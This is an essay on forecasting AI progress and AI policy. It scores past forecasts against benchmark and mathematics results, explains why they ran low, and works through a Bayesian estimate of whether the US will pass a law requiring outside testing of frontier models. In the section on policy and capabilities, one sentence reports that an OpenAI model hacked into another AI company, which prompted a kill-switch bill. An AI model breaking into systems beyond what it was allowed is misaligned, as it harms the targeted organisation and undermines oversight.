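Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a more mundane explanation from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see the case against this. McCluskey's main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. He pointed them to the work of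 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a theory of causality, but this person probably had other doubts that the two never discussed.

The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. Metaculus forecasters reacted more strongly to the same models. According to Astral Codex Ten, their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% about a year later, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

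The Forecasting Research Institute reports that it later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds, but they expected even the best one to narrow the gap by only about 5%.

### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

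By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI's results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the ratio between the two groups' probabilities.

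| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, and three involved the same kind of benchmark. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results were independent. If all four reflected a single surprise, the combined ratio would be nearer 3 to 1.

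Despite the experts' advantage on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60. So forecasters did not underestimate change in every field. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

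Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but didn't clearly beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so readers can't use these scores to choose between the long-run risk estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

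The scores measure how far off people were in 2022, not how they would have revised their forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran contests that come closer to testing this. In 2021, forecasters predicted AI's scores on benchmarks including MATH. They saw results far above what most had thought plausible, and then forecast again. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The contests therefore don't clearly favour either group, but they do show that one large surprise was not enough to correct the forecasts.

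### The same people, nine months later

LEAP measures revision more directly, because many of its panelists answered the same question twice. Asking the same people matters because they disagree so much. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

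Forecasts are also hard to compare when the question changes. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Hadshar reports that in a survey soon afterwards, which defined AGI differently, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The difference came from the new wording and the larger number of superforecasters who answered, not from growing pessimism about AI over a few weeks.

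LEAP's repeated question was about how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The rise of humans is level 10. Panelists gave each level a probability, from which the Forecasting Research Institute calculated an expected level:

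| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, and by the following spring they most often chose "technology of the century". Nine months of news seems to have brought the two groups closer together, which four months of debate did not do for the XPT participants, although the questions were very different.

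Although the averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their expected level by more than one point, compared with 15% who raised it by more than one. Some of those who lowered it may have had good reasons, such as seeing companies adopt AI slowly. But some of the movement is probably noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer to such a vague question twice. Nobody can say yet whether a rise of 0.20 or 0.39 was the right size. The second survey closed in May 2026, before AI solved any of the Prize Problems.

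The same survey included the forecast for time horizons at the end of 2026, which METR's measurement of Mythos nearly met while panelists were still answering. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Going from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 at the end of December takes 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days, which is close to the historical rate of one every 210 days. Greenblatt had reported the previous August that the doubling time for 2025 was about 135 days, which would have given 5.6 hours by the end of December, so the median expert in effect forecast a return to the older, slower trend. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's figures are for a 50% success rate and the survey's are for 80%.

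Panelists' forecasts had been too low before. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them. On such a small test, a few lucky solutions can change the score substantially. Still, the panel made these low forecasts two months after the institute published the XPT results, which should have served as a warning.

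Later waves have covered other subjects, so the spring comparison remains the best measure of how the panel has revised its views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which was about catastrophes, cybercrime and limits on model releases. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* presents the tenth, in June and July 2026, when panelists forecast health, economic growth and life satisfaction under slow and rapid AI progress.

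### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

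| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

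Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most panelists' but still far too low. Even the *AI 2027* scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high, though.

Forecasters' biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of the rank of a Prize Problem in about 2054. AI has since solved two such problems, with some human help. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge had developed with Claude,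 was confirmed by independent checkers in November. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd.

Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have given 2026 some chance. Someone who gave the event the same chance every year, with even odds by 2054, would have put the chance of it happening by the end of 2026 at about 4.5%. The median was badly off, but events with a 4.5% chance do sometimes happen. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

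Todd chose which forecasts to compare after seeing the results, and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The selection could therefore have made sceptics look worse. But the forecasts were on record before the results were known, and they include ones that Todd got wrong.

### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This was easier to forecast only for someone who already knew that better AI would take time to change the economy. A forecaster who had raised every AI estimate after the benchmark results would have been wrong about the economy, so having underestimated capabilities isn't a reason to raise economic forecasts by the same amount.

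People who extrapolated from trends also forecast some capabilities well. According to Astral Codex Ten, they had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench results of July 2026 nearly matched that prediction, showing the best systems roughly level with superforecasters.

### Why the forecasts were too low

One possible explanation is that forecasters started from the wrong base rates. According to LEAP, many panelists who gave low forecasts for the Prize Problems pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave 40% for 2030, thought even this rate was too high, because the problems were on average about a century old. These rates describe mathematicians working without capable AI. In the XPT, the superforecasters who dismissed AI as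 hype relied on a similar record of past disappointments.

The question's rules explain some of the low forecasts, but probably not most of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting period made a yes by 2027 almost impossible, and Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he gave 2% for this reason. The median expert gave 10%, so many experts must have ignored the rule or not known about it, and forecast only the mathematical progress.

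Forecasters may also have misjudged what earlier results implied. Some panelists dismissed the Olympiad gold medals because, as one mathematician wrote, the contest gives talented schoolchildren an afternoon to work on problems that known techniques can solve. In Bayesian terms, they thought gold medals were about as likely whether or not AI would soon solve research problems. Todd made a related mistake by expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

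Todd describes another mistake that made evidence look weaker than it was. Some forecasters judge benchmark gains in percentage points, so when a score rises from 2% to 4%, they expect another two points next time. That rise roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, whereas a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.2. These forecasters will therefore underestimate what a small gain on a very hard benchmark means.

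Forecasters also revised too slowly, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Those in Steinhardt's contests stayed too low after the first surprise, and LEAP's time-horizon forecast matched a trend that was already out of date. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible start, but he should have moved his forecast closer to the faster trend with each month that it continued. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected this mistake and the one about percentage points. His later forecast for time horizons, about 6 hours by the end of 2026, was nearly twice the panel's median and seemed on track in October.

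### One surprise or many

A long list of misses can exaggerate how badly people forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four AI milestones a 10% chance. If the milestones are independent, the chance of all four happening is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each milestone has a 60% chance, and that otherwise each has a 7.4% chance. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now about 1 in 150. (All these figures are invented.)

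Believing in a common cause makes the four misses more forgivable, but it also requires much larger updates along the way:

| Milestones reached so far | Chance that progress is fast | Chance of the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 78% | 48% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

After two milestones, this forecaster should no longer be surprised by a third. People who made all their forecasts at once, as in the XPT, had no chance to learn this way, so a single wrong belief about the speed of progress could explain all four of their misses on AI. Such a belief is a weaker explanation for the misses of people who forecast again after seeing earlier results. By late 2025, LEAP's panelists had seen AI beat expectations on several benchmarks and at the Olympiad, but their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was still too low. The most likely explanation is that many forecasters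 started too low and then revised too slowly, but these surveys can't show how much each error contributed.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

METR's pilot survey recorded how people expected particular results to change their forecasts. Researchers could repeat this before a major result, then ask for the forecasts again once the result was known. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

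- If priors were too low, people will move as far as they said they would, and their forecasts will catch up after a few surprises.
- If they misjudged likelihoods, they will also move as far as they said, but results they had called irrelevant will keep turning out to predict later progress.
- If they revise slowly, they will move less than they said they would.
- If the misses had a common cause, errors on different AI questions will rise and fall together, and will count as few tests however many questions there are.

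Researchers would also need to repeat some questions after a week without important news, to measure how much answers change for no reason. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the change between LEAP's two surveys was a response to evidence.

LEAP's questions already cover enough subjects for researchers to look for a common cause of forecasting errors. Superforecasters are sometimes less cautious than experts. In LEAP, they expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%. If superforecasters' forecasts prove too low on benchmarks and too high on drugs, general skepticism about AI would not explain both errors.

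Other XPT questions close in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

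## Forecasting and updating on AI policy

Most of those surveys asked what AI would be able to do. Forecasters can apply the same arithmetic to a law, a treaty or an enforcement decision, but these outcomes depend on a fairly small group of people, many of whom speak in public to influence one another. A bill can fail at any of several stages, there are few precedents for regulating AI, and a published forecast can change what politicians attempt.

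The example here is whether the United States will enact a law by the end of 2027 that requires outside testing of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The likelihoods and stage probabilities for this example are illustrative.

### What would count as a yes

On September 29, 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the accord's terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are voluntary and no law requires the audits, though someone who read only the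 headlines might think the question had already resolved as yes.

"Outside testing" could also mean several things. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under consideration in early December. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. An auditor might also read a company's safety records without running the model.

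The date a forecast refers to can also be ambiguous. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a law signed in December 2027 might require little testing before the middle of 2029. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some rules in the EU's AI Act, and a question about whether the EU would "delay" the Act could close at the proposal, at the final vote, or when the original deadline passed.

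The question in this example resolves yes only if a federal statute enacted by December 31, 2027 obliges at least one frontier developer to let outsiders test or audit its models. Executive orders and voluntary pledges don't count, and the obligation doesn't have to be in effect yet.

### A base rate for laws

Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced about 16,000 bills, and 274 of them, fewer than 2%, became law. That is the rate for a single bill, but the question is whether any bill requiring outside testing will pass. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September. If 40 of them would require testing and each had an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. This is far too high because the bills aren't independent,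 since the same party leaders and president can stop all of them.

A narrower reference class is the years in which Congress could have passed such a law. It passed none in 2023, 2024 or 2025, and had not passed one in 2026 by September. If 2026 also ends without one, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance (17%) for 2027. With Davidson's correction and a first-year chance of 1 in 10, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 14 (7%).

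Individual attempts help explain the failures. A 269-page bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which followed in July with support from members of both parties and provided for independent audits.

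Congress has stalled on other technology too. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill on children's online safety that has repeatedly got stuck, and a 2024 Senate working group on AI whose recommendations led to little. It also notes that Congress acted fast in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator. So the base rate probably combines a rate for ordinary years with a very different one for emergencies.

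States offer a more encouraging reference class. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's history suggests that outside checks are the hardest part to enact. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits. A year later he signed SB 53, which doesn't require them.

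A prior of 10%, as of early September 2026, fits between the two estimates for Congress. Anything from 5% to 20% would be defensible.

### What a public statement is worth

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more oversight and for companies to pace AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) find this remarkable because most businesses have always fought limits on competition.

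It was less surprising to people who had followed these companies. Amodei had already argued for mandatory testing of frontier models in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, and no law followed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in that position might call for pacing whether or not it would push for a law.

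Suppose the law has a 14% chance of passing if the companies will really work for it, and an 8% chance if they will quietly resist. A forecaster who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they will work for it starts with a 10% chance of a law. Companies that plan to work for it would certainly make the statement of support, but those that plan to resist would also make it 80% of the time, since it makes them look responsible. Hearing the statement therefore raises the chance that the companies mean it from 33% to 38%, and the chance of a law from 10% to only 10.3%.

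Even proof that the companies were sincere would raise the forecast only to 14%, because they don't vote in Congress. Whether Amodei is sincere therefore changes the forecast by at most four percentage points.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei disclosed in a second essay on November 30. If companies that mean what they say would accept such a delay 30% of the time and other companies 10%, the chance that Anthropic and its peers mean it rises from 38% to 65%. The chance of a law rises to about 12%. This increase is still small, but it is more than five times as large as the one from the September statements.

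A company's private lobbying can also be informative. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026) relays a Politico report about a draft law that Anthropic was circulating in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the model risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Writing a bill takes more effort than writing an essay, which suggests that Anthropic wanted a law, though the high threshold suggests that it wanted a limited one. For a forecasting question about testing rather than blocking, the effort and the high threshold roughly cancel out as evidence.

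### The autumn's evidence, piece by piece

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Almost anyone could have predicted this criticism, so it should do little to lower a forecast of the law's chances. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that Sacks had told the network in September, "I think this is becoming a panic." Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, writes that Sacks prefers product liability to a system in which the government approves models.

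A remark Sacks made in October deserves more weight. Anthropic's draft would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Sacks thought this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he also wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A habitual opponent is much less likely to concede a point than to object again, and is somewhat more likely to concede one if the White House might one day accept a law.

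The latest news from Congress is the most relevant. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. Both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models. Democrats, who have pressed harder for AI rules, will take control of Congress in January. But of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the new version.

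The table starts from 10% and multiplies the odds at each row. The likelihoods for the companies' statements and for the six-week delay come from the sincerity calculation, and the rest are guesses.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the law will pass | Likelihood if it won't | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September: company leaders back pacing | 89% | 86% | 1.03 | 10% |
| October: Sacks's partial concession | 13% | 10% | 1.3 | 13% |
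| November: Amodei's proposal and the six-week delay | 20% | 17% | 1.18 | 15% |
| November: Sacks's "regulatory capture" reply | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 14% |
| December: stronger bills and a coming Democratic Congress | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 20% |

Only the last row moves the forecast by more than three points. The forecast would stay at 14% if that row's ratio were 1 and rise to 33% if it were 3. An hour of research is therefore better spent on Congress than on the executives' essays.

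The table deliberately omits some news. On the day Amodei published his November proposal, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. These statements don't get separate rows because they came within hours of one another and have much the same causes. The table also omits the voluntary accord because it could make a law either less or more likely. It may persuade some members of Congress that they don't need a law, but it also creates auditors and routines that a law could make compulsory.

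### The path through Congress

A forecaster who breaks the path into stages has to say how the law would pass, unlike one who only multiplies likelihood ratios. The Congress elected in 2024 ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed lapses then, so supporters would have to reintroduce all three bills. Each probability below assumes that the bill has completed the earlier stages.

| Stage in 2027 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
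|---|---|---|
| A bill requiring outside testing leaves committee | 60% | 60% |
| The House passes it | 70% | 42% |
| The Senate passes it | 40% | 17% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 50% | 8% |

The Senate is the hardest stage because ending debate usually takes 60 votes, so a bill will need support from both parties. One possible bargain is for Congress to require testing and in return override state AI laws. The June draft in the House would have suspended some of those laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden them. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which makes them easier for Democrats to support but removes something Republicans might have accepted in exchange for testing requirements.

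The 50% for the last stage is the chance that Trump signs a testing law if one reaches him. By then the bill will already have won over a good many Republican senators, probably with his staff's involvement. ABC News reports that Trump led the opposition to new rules in September and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". But he signed the voluntary accord two weeks after that remark, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise his administration's current approach. Someone asked today whether he would sign a testing law might say 15%. Using that figure here would cut the final answer to under 3%, and would repeat Nate Silver's mistake of treating related stages as if they were separate.

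The table also leaves out another route, the annual defence bill, to which Congress often attaches unrelated measures. If there is an 8% chance of a testing requirement becoming law this way when the main route fails, the total rises from 8% to about 16%. That is reasonably close to the 20% from the likelihood ratios, given how rough the inputs are. A large gap would have meant that one of the two calculations contained an assumption the forecaster didn't really believe.

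Dividing the forecast into stages also lets a forecaster work out in advance how much to update. On the main route, a committee vote would raise the chance of a law from 8% to 14%, House passage to 20%, and Senate passage to 50%. A hearing at which members of both parties say that something must be done completes none of these stages. Without progress, the forecast should fall as the deadline approaches.

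### When a forecast changes the outcome

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the weeks after them. Because of this forecast, he pursued a narrower bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" under their own control. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that this seemed to him the only idea that could pass soon. His narrower bill would not count as a yes here.

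Published odds can have the same effect. On October 10, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the Clarity Act, a bill on US cryptocurrency regulation, a 5% chance of becoming law. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026) told investors that hopes for the bill were "nearly off the table". A lobbyist who believed this might move to another cause, which would make the 5% more accurate than when traders set it.

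A little algebra shows what a forecaster can do about this. Suppose a testing law has a 5% chance if everyone expects it to fail, and each extra point in a widely read forecast adds half a point by attracting supporters. If the published forecast is f, the real chance is:

p = 5% + f / 2

Publishing a forecast of 30% makes the real chance 20%, so the forecast is too high even though it raised the bill's chances. Only a forecast of 10% is self-consistent, since 5% + 10% / 2 = 10%. If high forecasts mobilise opponents instead, the relation might be p = 30% − f / 2, where p is the real chance and f is the published forecast, and the self-consistent forecast is 20%. If supporters wait to join until a bill looks likely to pass, a low forecast and a high one can both be self-consistent. Nobody can then tell which is correct without knowing which one people will believe.

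This effect is probably tiny for most forecasts of AI policy, because few legislators read them. It matters more when a senator or party leader predicts that a bill will fail, because that prediction can be close to a decision.

### Forecasts on settled questions

The RAND crowd's nearly perfect score came from a single question, about federal AI legislation in 2025. A few more outcomes give a better idea of how hard policy questions can be:

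| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Will California's SB 1047 become law? | No, vetoed in September 2024 |
| Will Congress bar states from enforcing AI laws in its 2025 budget bill? | No, removed by the Senate 99 to 1 |
| Will California's SB 53 become law? | Yes, signed in September 2025 |
| Will a federal law regulate AI in 2025? | No |

Someone who applied a 2% base rate to all four would have a Brier score of 0.240, hardly better than the 0.250 for saying 50% every time. Nearly all the penalty comes from SB 53. Saying 25% every time would have scored 0.188, but the one-in-four frequency was known only afterward.

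Updating at each stage would not necessarily have fixed this. Newsom signs more than four in five of the bills that reach him. A forecaster who gave both California bills an 85% chance once they reached his desk would have scored 0.02 on SB 53 and 0.72 on SB 1047. The average, 0.37, is worse than the 0.25 earned by giving each bill a 50% chance. The two bills differed in their content and their opponents. OpenAI and prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed SB 1047. SB 53 was narrower, and Anthropic had endorsed it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53 a year later, so forecasters have a good deal left to predict even after a bill is signed.

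The fight over state laws also shows how quickly a political forecast can become outdated. The House passed its version of the budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and less than six weeks later the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws. Under a loosely worded forecasting question, that order might have counted as federal preemption even though Congress had passed no such law.

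Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good model for keeping records of political forecasts. The group, which monitors American democracy, shows probabilities from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems side by side. It adjusts the experts' figures for pessimism and keeps annulled questions on the page so that the record is complete. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. One AI system made its forecasts on June 16, while the Metaculus figures date from August 11, so the crowd had eight more weeks of political news.

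### How policy and capabilities affect each other

Better AI can make a law more likely. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the incident. A law can also slow AI progress. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow.

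A forecaster who treats the two as separate will make mistakes. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a testing law that also restricts development has a 30% chance of passing if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The overall chance is 20%. Now take some milestone, such as fully automated AI research by the end of 2030, with these invented probabilities:

| | Milestone reached with the law | Milestone reached without it |
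|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 80% |
| Slow progress | 15% | 20% |

The law makes the milestone less likely in both rows. But if the law passes, the chance that progress was fast rises to 75%, so the chance of the milestone is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 15%, or about 49%. If the law doesn't pass, the chance that progress was fast falls to about 44%, and the chance of the milestone is 46%. A legislator who compared the 49% with the 46% would wrongly conclude that the law speeds AI up.

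Comparing forecasts of AI progress with and without a law doesn't isolate the law's effect, because its passage is evidence about AI progress as well as a cause of slower progress. To estimate the effect, a forecaster has to compare outcomes with and without the law from the same starting speed of progress. Conditional questions on forecasting platforms don't usually hold that speed fixed, so forecasts of what will happen if the law passes also reflect whatever made it pass.

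The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by leaving policy out of its forecasts. Since August 2026, it has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its authors had been assuming there would be none. Differences between its older and newer dates may therefore reflect a change in what was being forecast rather than a change in the authors' views.

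In the invented example, the milestone has a 50% chance if no law intervenes, the average of 80% and 20%, and about a 47% chance once the possible law is taken into account. The gap is small because the law is unlikely and only moderately effective. A 60% chance of a treaty that halted frontier training would make it much larger. So a reader who wants to predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive has to adjust the group's dates for how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay the result. By early December the assumption of maximum speed was already slightly false, since Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks.
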